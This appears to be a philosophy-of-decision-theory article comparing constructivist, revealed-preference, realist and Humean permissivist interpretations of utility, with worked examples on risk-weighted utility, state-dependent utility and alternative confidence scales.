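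Luce and Raiffa also warned against treating differences in utility as amounts of feeling. In one example, a man is indifferent between paying $9 for certain and a 50% chance of paying $10. If paying nothing has utility 1 and paying $10 has utility 0, then paying $9 has utility 1/2. Paying $9 instead of $10 therefore raises his utility as much as paying nothing instead of $9. They refused to conclude that he would enjoy the two improvements equally, because he might simply dislike gambling.

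A woman who doesn't mind gambling at all could have the same utilities as the man. She has exactly $10 and needs $1 for the bus home, so losing the tenth dollar would bother her as much as losing the first nine. She is indifferent between the same two options as he is, so her utilities are also 1, 1/2 and 0. If their preferences agree in every other lottery over these three outcomes, as the axioms require, we can't tell them apart by any of those preferences. The case suggests that we read both "how much they dislike the loss" and "how much they dislike the risk" into the number, and a constructivist sees no need to choose between them. The same point applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's own example of tea, coffee and milk. A person who takes the coffee over the coin toss may like coffee almost as much as tea, or may just dislike coin tosses.

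Constructivism also makes it easier to explain why a rational person should care about the *average* utility of a lottery. In The_Duck's example, a person finds slaps with money (worth 1) exactly as good as an even chance of the prize (worth 2) or the status quo (worth 0). These utilities already reflect the person's caution, because they are based on that judgment. Luce and Raiffa call it another fallacy to think that a cautious person would take the certain option because its utility varies less. Someone who thinks that 0, 1 and 2 are strengths of desire can't say that the numbers already include caution, and has to explain why it would be irrational to be cautious about satisfying one's desires.

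### Defining preference by choice

Luce and Raiffa started from preferences and left open what a preference is. Samuelson had proposed in 1938 that economists could define preference in terms of choice, an approach he later called the theory of revealed preference. If a shopper buys a basket of bread when she could have afforded a basket of fruit, she has revealed a preference for the bread. If she then buys the fruit in a week when she could have afforded the bread, her choices conflict. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, cites later theorems by Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat, which show when a consistent ranking can represent a pattern of choices. The article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* compares von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach to Samuelson's because both involve something like an imagined experiment that tests whether people's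 behaviour satisfies certain axioms.

The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer revived this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which they circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. They were responding to economists who wanted to test economic models against psychology and brain research. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they held that a person prefers one option to another if and only if the person would choose it when given the opportunity, and that "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing. On this view, if someone would choose Omega's hell, a brain scan showing that they dread it would be no evidence against the claim that they prefer it, because the claim is only about what they would choose.

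A commentary at Econlib (2006) agreed that findings in one field can't contradict findings in another if they are about completely different things, but it criticised Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to separating economics from psychology by definition. The criticism is fair because a definition can make psychological evidence irrelevant to a model without improving the model's predictions of what people will choose.

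Critics of revealed preference also point out that a choice depends on what the person believes. Imagine that someone picks the hell and the riches because they are sure Omega is bluffing about the hell. Their choice doesn't show that they prefer torture followed by riches to the slaps. Moscati reports this argument from Daniel Hausman, Richard Bradley and Francesco Guala, who conclude that preferences can't be identified with choices. Thoma, who defends revealed preference, partly concedes the point. She thinks economists must describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. The choice here would then be between two slaps and a large sum of money with an empty threat attached. This solves the problem but lets some psychology back in, in the form of beliefs but not desires.

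Preferences that nobody could act on are harder to deal with. Ran Spiegler and Andrew Caplin observe that many economic models use preferences between situations that the person can't choose, and Moscati notes that Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation is among them. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Thoma's survey gives an example from Broome, who imagines comparing an orange with "an apple when the alternative is a banana". By definition, the alternative to this apple is a banana, so nobody can choose between it and the orange. Yet the completeness axiom may require a preference between them. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, it is unclear what this preference could be.

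Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading starts from how decision theory describes outcomes. Many philosophers take decision theory to be a more exact version of everyday explanations, such as "she drank from the mug because she wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it". The desire here is simply to drink coffee, but outcomes in decision theory are far more detailed, so the matching preference would be for something like drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma argues that it is implausible to credit people with mental states this detailed, even in many cases where they act intentionally and for good reasons. Someone who reaches for a mug without much thought has probably never compared such outcomes.

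If preferences are only descriptions of choices, the problem goes away, because nobody has to have the detailed thought. An economist can first describe the pattern of someone's choices, then use it to work out which simpler desires they have. The behavioural reading also leaves open how people choose, which Thoma considers its main attraction. Choices can come from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful calculation, and the same formal apparatus can describe them all if they are consistent. Researchers have even applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons.

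Moscati agrees that leaving the causes of choice in a "black box" has these benefits, but complains that Thoma doesn't weigh them against the drawbacks. Thoma accepts that it might be worth opening the box when people systematically violate the theory, which is why behavioural economists want to open it. The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer differently, arguing that economics is about whole markets, where the quirks of individuals can be ignored. This would justify a constructivist reading of market demand, but it doesn't help to interpret the utilities of one person deciding what to say to Omega.

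Treating the person choosing as a black box is most useful to an observer who wants to describe or predict choices. It is less useful to the person choosing, who can't wait to see what they choose and then use the preference this reveals as advice about that choice. Critics also say that a constructivist can't explain choices, but the problem of giving advice arises even for someone who doesn't want explanations.

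### The guidance problem

In The_Duck's example, the first agent's numbers give slaps with money a higher expected utility than a lottery with a 1% chance of torture-then-riches and a 99% chance of the prize. But these numbers represent a complete set of preferences that already includes preferring the slaps to this lottery, so the calculation only restates that preference. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, anyone who satisfies von Neumann's conditions and always chooses a most preferred option automatically maximises expected utility.

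Someone with the same break-even chances who prefers the lottery violates the axioms and has no utility function, so the instruction "maximise your expected utility" gives them nothing to maximise. Thoma concludes in a survey that, in one sense, the instruction is meaningless for constructivists. People who obey the axioms already follow it, and it is empty for everyone else. The problem doesn't arise if utility is strength of desire, because desires have strengths even when a person's preferences are inconsistent.

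Luce and Raiffa's account of utility contains a reply. People seldom have a complete set of preferences, and may have clear views about simple gambles but none about complicated ones. In their example, a person ranks four prizes from A, the best, to D, the worst. The person finds B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D equally good, and likewise C and a gamble with a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of D. If A is given a utility of 1 and D a utility of 0, then B has a utility of 0.6 and C a utility of 0.2. The person then has to choose between two lotteries.

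| | A | B | C | D | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the prize | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Chances in the even lottery | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Chances in the uneven lottery | 15% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 0.48 |

Few people could say straight away which lottery they prefer. If this person accepts the axioms, their two simple judgements commit them to preferring the uneven one. They have learned something from the calculation, which didn't require knowing how strongly they desire any outcome.

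Strictly speaking, someone with no view about the two lotteries violates completeness, so they don't yet have a utility function when they ask for help. Thoma's survey describes the usual fix, which is to require only that the person's preferences *could* be extended to a complete set without breaking the other axioms. In Luce and Raiffa's example only one extension is possible, so the advice is definite. But suppose the person knows only that C ranks somewhere between B and D. Its utility could be anything between 0 and 0.6. The uneven lottery is better if C's utility is below 0.5 and the even lottery is better if it is above 0.5, so no calculation can settle the choice until the person decides how good C is.

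Metus's reader is in this position. They have trouble placing torture-then-riches, and The_Duck's procedure requires them to make that judgement before anyone can calculate anything. The reply works for new combinations of outcomes that a person has already evaluated, but doesn't help with an outcome that they haven't.

The person might see the result of the calculation and still firmly prefer the even lottery. They can give up this preference, or they can decide that C is better than they thought and raise its utility to 0.55, which makes the even lottery the better one. Both changes satisfy the axioms, so the axioms require a change but don't determine which one.

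### Advice to be coherent

Many constructivists accept this and say that they only meant to recommend coherence. Buchak separates two readings of "maximise expected utility". On the narrow reading, it means that given your utility function, you should maximise its expectation. On the wide reading, it means "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize", which is equivalent to an instruction to obey the axioms. On the constructivist view, someone who violates the axioms has no utility function, so they can't follow the narrow instruction. They can still follow the wide one by changing their preferences.

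Buchak compares this to logic. A person who believes that it is raining, that the match is off if it rains, and that the match is on has inconsistent beliefs. Logic doesn't determine which belief to drop, but nobody thinks that makes it useless. Whether each belief is reasonable given the evidence is a separate question. In the same way, the axioms test whether preferences are consistent with each other, whatever those preferences are for.

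This answers the charge that the instruction is empty, but it changes what decision theory is about. Philosophers often describe decision theory as a theory of taking the best means to one's ends. Thoma notes that constructivists tend to see it instead as a theory of what it is to have coherent preferences or ends. Buchak thinks the two views may be closer than they look. Suppose someone thinks one act is at least as good as another however things turn out, and better in at least one case that might arise, but doesn't prefer it. Their preferences are inconsistent, and they also fail to prefer the act they believe would better satisfy their preferences. Buchak adds that not all the axioms can be defended so directly.

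The philosopher David Velleman, whom Thoma's survey lists with James Dreier as a defender of constructivism, argues that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence makes them easier for themselves and others to understand. If someone's preferences obey the axioms, one utility function and one probability function describe them all.

Velleman's argument carries some weight, but it doesn't clearly favour expected utility. Someone who always picks the option with the best worst outcome would refuse any chance of torture-then-riches, however small, if they could have the status quo. They violate the continuity axiom, since no mixture of the prize and torture-then-riches is exactly as good to them as the status quo. Yet they are very easy to understand, arguably easier than the first agent in The_Duck's example, whose limit is 1 in 101. Velleman's argument supports having *some* simple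 pattern in one's preferences, but the case for expected utility in particular has to come from the axioms themselves.

Dreier's interest in constructivism comes from David Hume, who held that reason can't condemn a desire in itself. If Hume was right, a theory of rationality can assess little except how preferences fit together, and the axioms are the most developed account of that. A utility function that only summarises preferences suits such a theory well, because it adds no standard from outside those preferences.

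### New situations

According to Buchak's (2009) review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that a theory on which utility only measures preference and choice reveals preference is too weak. He grants that it can guide people to some extent, by telling them to make their preferences consistent, but argues that it can't restrict what they choose in new situations. Suppose that Omega offers someone an outcome they have never thought about. On this view, whether they take it or refuse it simply shows whether they preferred it, and neither choice conflicts with their earlier ones.

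The objection is less damaging if a preference is a judgement. Someone who has judged how good each prize is can then make a mistake about a new lottery between these prizes, as in Luce and Raiffa's example, and the axioms will reveal it. The objection still holds when the outcomes themselves are new, and it could extend to many more cases because a person can claim that almost any outcome is new. Suppose someone prefers slaps with money to the status quo, the status quo to a free lunch, and a free lunch to slaps with money. These preferences violate transitivity, but the person could remove the cycle by claiming that "slaps when I might have had lunch" and "slaps when I might have had neither" are different outcomes. According to Thoma's survey, several philosophers, including Dreier, conclude from such cases that the axioms need a further principle about when outcomes count as different.

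Broome's principle is that two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This would rule out the excuse about the lunch, but it uses a standard of rationality that doesn't come from the person's own preferences, which a follower of Hume can hardly accept. Dreier would count outcomes as different whenever there are circumstances in which the person has a strict preference between them. This test relies only on the person's preferences, but it may divide outcomes more finely than Broome's does, and the more finely we divide them, the less the axioms forbid. A constructivist who wants the axioms to forbid more has to make some judgement about which differences are worth caring about.

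Bermúdez also considers a version in which a person's real preference is their "considered" one, which exists only when what they choose agrees with what they say they prefer. This would allow some choices to be mistakes. But someone who says they would never accept torture and then accepts it has to decide whether to endorse the statement or the choice. According to Bermúdez, this is a new decision problem, and they can't solve it without already having a considered preference about which to endorse, and so on without end.

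He concludes that decision theory can't guide action, assess people's choices or predict them, because no single interpretation serves all three purposes and the purposes can't be separated. Buchak finds this last step unconvincing. She suggests that we might assess people only by what they do with the facts available to them. On this approach, someone who describes their options badly has made a mistake, but not the kind of irrationality that decision theory studies. A constructivist can accept this distinction, but would have to say that a person who places torture-then-riches at +50 after a moment's thought, and is consistent from then on, has met every requirement of decision theory.

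## The view that utility is a real quantity which preferences reveal

A realist, unlike a constructivist, can say that the person who settles on +50 may have the wrong number. If desires have strengths of their own, someone can misjudge them after a moment's thought, just as people misjudge how frightened they are. Preferences are then fallible evidence about utilities.

Daniel Bernoulli's theory of 1738 started from a quantity like this. He assumed that the satisfaction a small gain brings is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Satisfaction therefore rises with the logarithm of wealth, so going from 1,000 ducats to 2,000 adds as much satisfaction as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Preferences between gambles follow from these amounts of satisfaction. Someone with 1,000 ducats should be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double their wealth or halve it, because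 the possible gain in satisfaction equals the possible loss. Bernoulli also imagined a very poor man who holds a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price.

Jeremy Bentham took the quantity to be pleasure. In 1789 he listed the features that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller, starting with its intensity and duration. Omega's hell would be terrible by both measures, whatever the victim remembered or chose afterwards.

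Most realists today identify utility with strength of desire rather than with pleasure, since people also want things they will never experience, such as a good life for their grandchildren. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned every proposition a degree of desirability, which reflects how welcome the news would be that it is true. Suppose the traveller hears that she has won a holiday, and thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it is in Cardiff (desirability 1) and a 1/4 chance that it is in Amsterdam (desirability 0). The news has a desirability of 3/4, the average of the two desirabilities weighted by probability. Jeffrey didn't regard preference as more basic than probability or desirability, and wanted to show how the three are connected without reducing any of them to another.

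Realists treat representation theorems as methods of measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists seldom distinguish measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. Ramsey left some details of his theory unfinished because he thought that working them out would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when only two were valid. This comparison is natural if the theorem is a method of measurement, since it is hard to see how the other five places could be wrong if utility were only whatever the theorem delivers.

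### Inferring what nobody can observe

Dietrich and List defend the reality of mental states by pointing out that scientific theories are often about things scientists can't observe. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Palaeobiologists examine fossils to learn how life evolved. Similarly, an economist could use only people's choices as evidence and still have a theory about what people want. Gul and Pesendorfer need a much stronger claim, that economic theories have no content beyond their implications for choice.

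The positive argument has three premises. First, the best current theories of economic decisions are committed to mental states such as beliefs and preferences, meaning that the theories couldn't be true unless those states existed. The standard theory of particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson in the same way before anyone detected it. Second, researchers in any normal science treat whatever their best theories are committed to as real, unless they have special reasons to doubt those theories. Third, economics is a normal science.

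Dietrich and List use functionalism to answer the objection that accepting an economic theory commits us only to mathematical functions, which needn't stand for anything in the mind. On this view, a belief is whatever represents the world for the agent, and a preference is whatever directs the agent's actions. Anything in an agent that plays either role is a mental state, whatever it is made of.

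They illustrate the value of such explanations with a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner prepares food. We could try to explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's senses through its brain to its muscles, or we could say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the cat then smells food in the living room, the second explanation lets us predict straight away where it will go, whereas revising the first would require an enormous amount of information.

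Francesco Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, thinks that functionalism settles the argument too easily. If motivating action is enough to make something a mental state, he says, economists have been talking about mental states all along without knowing it, and it is unclear why they have argued so fiercely about whether preferences are mental. He thinks they really disagree about how far economists should study the psychology behind people's choices. He regards preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have very different causes in different agents, including committees. He compares preference to force in physics, where gravitation and electromagnetism need separate theories although both involve forces.

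Showing that preferences are real also doesn't show that utilities are. A constructivist who regards preferences as judgements can accept all three premises, agree that preferences are real, and still think that Bangkok's 3/4 only records which lottery the traveller finds as good as Bangkok. To establish that utilities are real, a realist has to show that strengths of desire explain something that a ranking of lotteries doesn't.

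### Explaining choices, and failing to maximise

Realists reverse Luce and Raiffa's order of explanation and say that a person prefers A to B because they want A more. Bernoulli's poor man sells his lottery ticket because the first 9,000 ducats would change his life and the next 11,000 would matter much less to him. If his utilities only summarised his preferences between gambles, they couldn't also explain why he has those preferences.

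Several explanations can fit the same pattern of choices. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company. These hypotheses could all predict the same choices, but they differ on what the guest would say if asked for an honest explanation, and some may fit the rest of the guest's behaviour better than others. Dietrich and List conclude that one of them can be true even if the guest's choices alone don't show which.

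Realism also allows people to have a utility function and fail to maximise its expectation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of weakness of will, when someone gives in to a temptation knowing that this isn't the way to get what they want. They also mention people who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

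We could protect the theory by saying that these people love a bargain on groceries, or that the temptation briefly changed their utilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that utility would then be whatever remains of a preference after we subtract the person's beliefs, and that this remainder would include every bias and impulse. This would bring back the guidance problem, because nobody could fail to maximise such a quantity. Jeffrey's subtler account is that a dieter who eats the cake prefers eating it but would prefer not to have that preference. According to Meacham and Weisberg, this leaves nothing to criticise in what the dieter *does*, because eating the cake still maximises expected utility.

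They also consider the constructivist's suggestion that decision theory should only tell people to have preferences that some utility function describes. They object that this doesn't tell anyone which option to take, because every option maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The objection is right about a single choice in isolation, but it is weaker when a person's other preferences leave only one consistent answer, as with Luce and Raiffa's two lotteries.

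In Meacham and Weisberg's most extreme case of preferences differing from desires, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences do not change. He now badly wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem would therefore still assign him his old utilities, which no longer describe what he desires.

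Someone who thinks that desires exist independently of preferences can accept this story. A functionalist will be suspicious of it, because a desire that never moves Holmes to do anything hardly seems to be a desire. But Meacham and Weisberg note, following the philosopher David Christensen, that beliefs and desires are connected to emotions such as anger and fear as well as to preferences. If Holmes were thrilled to hear that Adler was hurt, a functionalist would have some reason to say that he wanted it. In the same way, functionalism can make sense of the dieter, whose desire to lose weight usually guides what they eat and explains their regret when it doesn't.

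### Two explanations of the same bets

A drawback of this view is that, if utilities exist apart from preferences, a utility function can fit someone's preferences without being theirs. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to describing a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. The description fits what the machine does, even though the machine isn't a teller.

Consider someone who is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if it stays dry. We might infer that they think rain and dry weather equally likely. But perhaps they think there is only a 1/3 chance of rain, and would enjoy the prize twice as much on a wet day. Giving the prize a utility of 2 in rain and 1 in dry weather, and giving no prize a utility of 0, the two bets are worth

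1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3.

Utilities that vary in this way with the state of the world are called *state-dependent*. More bets won't help if rain doubles the value of every prize. Take any bet that pays x in rain and y in dry weather. For someone with equal probabilities and constant utilities, it is worth ½u(x) + ½u(y). For someone who expects rain with probability 1/3 and values everything twice as much in rain, it is worth

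1/3 × 2u(x) + 2/3 × u(y) = 2/3 × [u(x) + u(y)].

The second person's figure is always 4/3 of the first person's, so the two people rank every bet on the weather in the same order. Watching whether they pack an umbrella won't tell them apart either, if we treat packing one as another bet on the weather.

The same trick works for other probabilities. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, gives the general recipe. Let p(s) be the probability of state s that fits someone's preferences together with a constant utility function u. We can replace p with another probability function c, provided that c gives a positive probability to every state that p does, and give outcome x in state s the utility

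v(x, s) = [p(s)/c(s)] × u(x).

Multiplying v by c(s) gives p(s)u(x) again, so the expected utility of every act is unchanged. In the example, the recipe gives 1.5u(x) in rain and 0.75u(x) in dry weather, which is the same two-to-one ratio in different units.

Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function only because it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state. If a person values a prize differently on wet and dry days, we could try to satisfy this assumption by treating "the prize on a wet day" and "the prize on a dry day" as different outcomes. But this would add to the strange acts that Savage's agent has to rank, such as one that yields the prize on a wet day when the day is dry.

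### A gamble worth $25

The rain example involves uncertainty about a probability, but a preference can have more than one explanation even when everyone knows the probabilities, as with Luce and Raiffa's bus passenger and reluctant gambler. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes a similar pair, who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, while Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but dislikes the risk of going home with nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat the second $50 as worth less than the first to both of them. If Bob's desire for money really is proportional to the amount, a realist will say the theory misrepresents him.

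Buchak's alternative theory gives attitudes to risk a place of their own. She starts by rewriting the expected utility of a gamble with two outcomes as the utility of the worse outcome, plus the possible gain multiplied by its probability p:

u(worse) + p × [u(better) − u(worse)].

She then replaces p with r(p), where the *risk function* r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and describes how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst case. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain counts for only a quarter of the gain. Whether it is rational to weigh risks like this is a separate dispute.

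Suppose someone thinks an even chance of $100 or nothing is exactly as good as $25 for certain. They might be an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the money they win. The gamble is then worth ½ × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of $25. Or their utility might equal the amount of money they win, and their risk function might be r(p) = p². The gamble is then worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25.

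We can't find out which rule is true by varying the chance of winning the $100, because the two rules agree for every chance p from 0 to 1. The square-root rule gives the gamble a utility of 10p, which is the utility of $100p² for certain. The risk-weighted rule multiplies $100 by p², which also gives $100p².

The two rules do give different values for a gamble with a better worst case. Under the square-root rule, an even chance of $100 or $36 has a utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, so it is as good as $64. Under the risk-weighted rule, it is worth 36 + ¼ × (100 − 36) = $52. Someone following the square-root rule would therefore refuse to swap the gamble for $60, while someone following the risk-weighted rule would accept, so a person's choice rules out one of the two.

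| Gamble | Square-root utility, r(p) = p | Utility equal to money, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $1 | $1 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $25 |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $81 | $81 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36 | $64 | $52 |
| 50% chance of $100, 25% chance of $36, 25% chance of nothing | $42.25 | $36.25 |

The last row shows how the risk-weighted rule works with more than two outcomes. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is nothing. It then adds r(0.75) × 36 = 20.25 for the 75% chance of getting at least $36, and r(0.5) × 64 = 16 for the 50% chance of getting a further $64.

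The difference affects The_Duck's numbers too. The first agent put torture-then-riches at −100 and the prize at 2. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² has the same break-even chances. If the status quo is still 0 and slaps with money are still 1, this risk-weighting agent puts the prize at 4. They put torture-then-riches at only about −50, because part of their reluctance comes from caution about risk.

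The first agent narrowly preferred slaps with money to a gamble with a 1% chance of torture-then-riches and a 99% chance of the prize. For the risk-weighting agent, this gamble is worth about −50 + 0.98 × 54, or roughly 3, so they should take it. They accept the chance of torture despite being more cautious about risk, because the same two break-even chances imply that they dread torture less and like the prize more than the first agent does.

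Buchak argues that even a constructivist has to care about such differences, since the wrong explanation of one preference leads to wrong predictions about others. She cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected-utility maximiser would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining *any* amount of money. Hardly anyone has preferences like that. Someone like Bob with r(p) = p² refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

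Further preferences can therefore show whether someone is like Alice or Bob, at least if these two explanations are the only candidates. But in the rain example, no bet on the weather could distinguish the two people.

### Which descriptions say the same thing

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised the problem in a more general form. We can describe the confidence of anyone who maximises expected utility with the number 9p + 1 instead of the probability p, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. These numbers aren't probabilities, but they still fit the person's preferences if we also change the rule for combining them with utilities. For each outcome, we multiply confidence by utility as before, but we subtract the utility from each product before adding up the results.

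In Thoma's example of the year on a boat, the agent's confidence that the boat is sound is 5.5 on this scale, and so is their confidence that it isn't. The value of the boat is

(5.5 × 200 − 200) + (5.5 × 20 − 20) = 990,

while the value of staying at home is 10 × 100 − 100 = 900. These are nine times the old figures of 110 and 100, so the agent still chooses the boat. Zynda asked why we should think that the agent's confidence has the structure of a probability at all.

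He suggested that only the features shared by every successful description are real. According to Meacham and Weisberg, and also Elliott, he thought the shared feature is the order in which the person ranks events by likelihood. On this reading, it may be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that they think it is *much* more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think this throws away too much. People hardly need to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would have to think harder if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that they are far more confident of one claim than the other in the first pair, but almost equally confident of both in the second. A bare ranking can't express that difference. People may also bet out of habit when two things seem almost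 equally likely, though a bigger gap would override the habit. Much the same goes for desires, since it seems easier to choose between a slap and a year of torture than between two kinds of sandwich.

Elliott argues in a draft that realists can keep these magnitudes without insisting on one set of numbers. He compares confidence with length. When we put a 2-metre plank end to end with a 3-metre plank, we add the numbers and get 5. We could instead record each length m as 2 to the power m, so that the planks are 4 and 8, and *multiply* to get 32. The two scales use different rules for combining lengths but describe the same planks. We would have to rewrite physical laws to suit the new scale, just as Zynda had to change the rule for evaluating acts. Elliott therefore thinks Zynda was wrong to count as real only what all the descriptions have in common.

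Elliott requires more than a fit with the same preferences. There must also be a translation that converts each component of one theory separately, turning each old number into one new number. The translation must preserve how beliefs and desires jointly determine preferences, for every combination the theory allows. Zynda's scale meets these requirements because p always becomes 9p + 1, whatever the person wants. The rain example fails because the prize has a single utility of 1 on the first account, which no such translation can turn into both 2 and 1.

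Elliott also considers someone whose confidence in an event is a distorted version of p, and whose risk function exactly reverses the distortion. For example, they might be about 0.71 confident that a fair coin will land heads, and have a risk function that squares this back to 0.5. They would make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser whose confidence in heads is 0.5. If the risk function describes an attitude to risk, the two people have different minds, because only one is neutral about risk. We could also read the distorted confidence and the risk function as two parts of what the simpler theory calls confidence. But then 0.71 describes only one part, so it still doesn't mean what 0.5 means in the simpler theory.

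*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sorts realists into several kinds according to which descriptions they count as equivalent to ordinary expected utility. A numerical realist accepts no alternatives, and a scalar realist accepts only a change of unit. Elliott's own position is structural realism.

| Alternative description | Scalar realist | Structural realist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|
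| Multiply every probability by 10 | Same | Same | Same |
| Zynda's 9p + 1, with a rule that subtracts | Different | Same | Same |
| 10 to the power p, with a rule that multiplies | Different | Same | Same |
| Distorted confidence, reversed by a risk function | Different | Different | Same |
| Different probabilities, offset by state-dependent utilities | Different | Different | Same |

We can use Elliott's test to determine when two descriptions of a person's mind conflict, but not which one is true. A structural realist still has to find out whether the person who is indifferent between the bets on the weather gives rain a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

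### If no preference could show the difference

The constructivist's answer is in the last column. All these descriptions fit exactly the same preferences, so for the constructivist no further fact makes one correct and the others wrong. Asking whether the prize is *really* worth twice as much in rain is like asking whether a temperature is really 10 degrees Celsius or 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

Dietrich and List distinguish cases where our evidence fits two theories and one of them is true, although we can't tell which, from cases where there is no fact for the theories to disagree about. The zero and unit of utility seem to belong to the second kind, as most economists would agree. The rain example looks much more like the first, although the constructivist treats it as the second. The two accounts disagree about how likely the person thinks rain is, and we normally have ways to find this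 out. We could ask the person, check whether they have just read a forecast that gave a 1/3 chance of rain, or see how surprised they are when it pours.

It also matters which preferences the constructivist includes. Suppose that Omega can control tomorrow's weather and will toss a fair coin to decide it. The person can choose to receive the prize if it rains or if it stays dry. They know that each has a chance of 1/2, so their own opinion about the weather no longer matters. If the prize is equally good in both kinds of weather, they will be indifferent. If it is worth twice as much in rain, they will prefer to have it in rain, since ½ × 2 is more than ½ × 1. Their preference in this case therefore reveals a difference that bets on the natural weather could not.

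A constructivist can accept this and say that the difference has become real because a preference now reveals it. This is consistent, but it makes the view depend on purely imaginary choices, the kind that believers in revealed preference find hardest to accommodate. It also leaves out the realist's explanation that the person already enjoyed the prize more in rain before anybody mentioned Omega.

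Realists shouldn't rely on the theorems to show that utility is real, however. Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who identifies a theorem's utilities with real desires faces a dilemma. If this is a factual claim about people, it needs evidence from psychology, and they think the evidence so far is against it. If it is true by definition, no evidence can refute it, but we then need a reason to think the defined quantity has anything to do with desire. It doesn't help to claim only that the numbers *would* match people's desires if their preferences obeyed the axioms, since nobody has studied such people. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to announcing that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. They prefer to treat degrees of belief and desire as theoretical notions from everyday psychology, and to let further research determine what these are and whether they are viable.

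Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic reading to say how they ought to choose. The case for realism as description is strong, because realism makes sense of the dieter and the dinner guest and gives us a reason to look for evidence beyond the choices we started with.

Advice is harder for the realist because a person's preferences can be consistent and still conflict with his desires. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who prefers to pour a fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it would maximise his expected utility. His preferences might obey every axiom, since they could match those of a perfectly consistent puritan, so the axioms alone give him no reason to drink. A realist who wants to call him irrational needs an extra principle to connect his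 preferences with his desires, and Bob would ask why that principle should require him to follow the average and ignore the worst case. The behaviouristic reading avoids Bob's question, but someone who accepts it can't say that Jones is pouring away what he most wants.

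## The view that any consistent preferences are permitted

Suppose Jones's desires changed to match his preferences, so that he wanted to pour the whisky down the sink more than he wanted to drink it. A permissivist about preferences would then have no objection. On this view, it is irrational to have preferences that conflict with each other, but no preference is irrational because of its content.

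David Hume gave the view its most famous statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of knowingly preferring a lesser good to a greater one. Mamou (2018) quotes the passage at length in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

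Hume's reason was that desires can't be true or false. As Buchak explains, he thought that reason deals with abstract reasoning and with cause and effect, whereas a passion is an "original existence". Someone's belief that it is raining is false if it isn't raining, but no fact about the weather could make their desire for rain false. Hume allowed that we call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false judgement, but he thought the fault then lies in the judgement.

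In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean believes only that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean also believes that some *patterns* of preference are irrational, and this is the permissivist position. One such pattern is a mismatch between means and ends. Someone who wants to reach Cardiff quickly, knows that the train is faster than the bus, and has no feelings about either shouldn't prefer the bus. The other patterns are inconsistencies, such as intransitive preferences.

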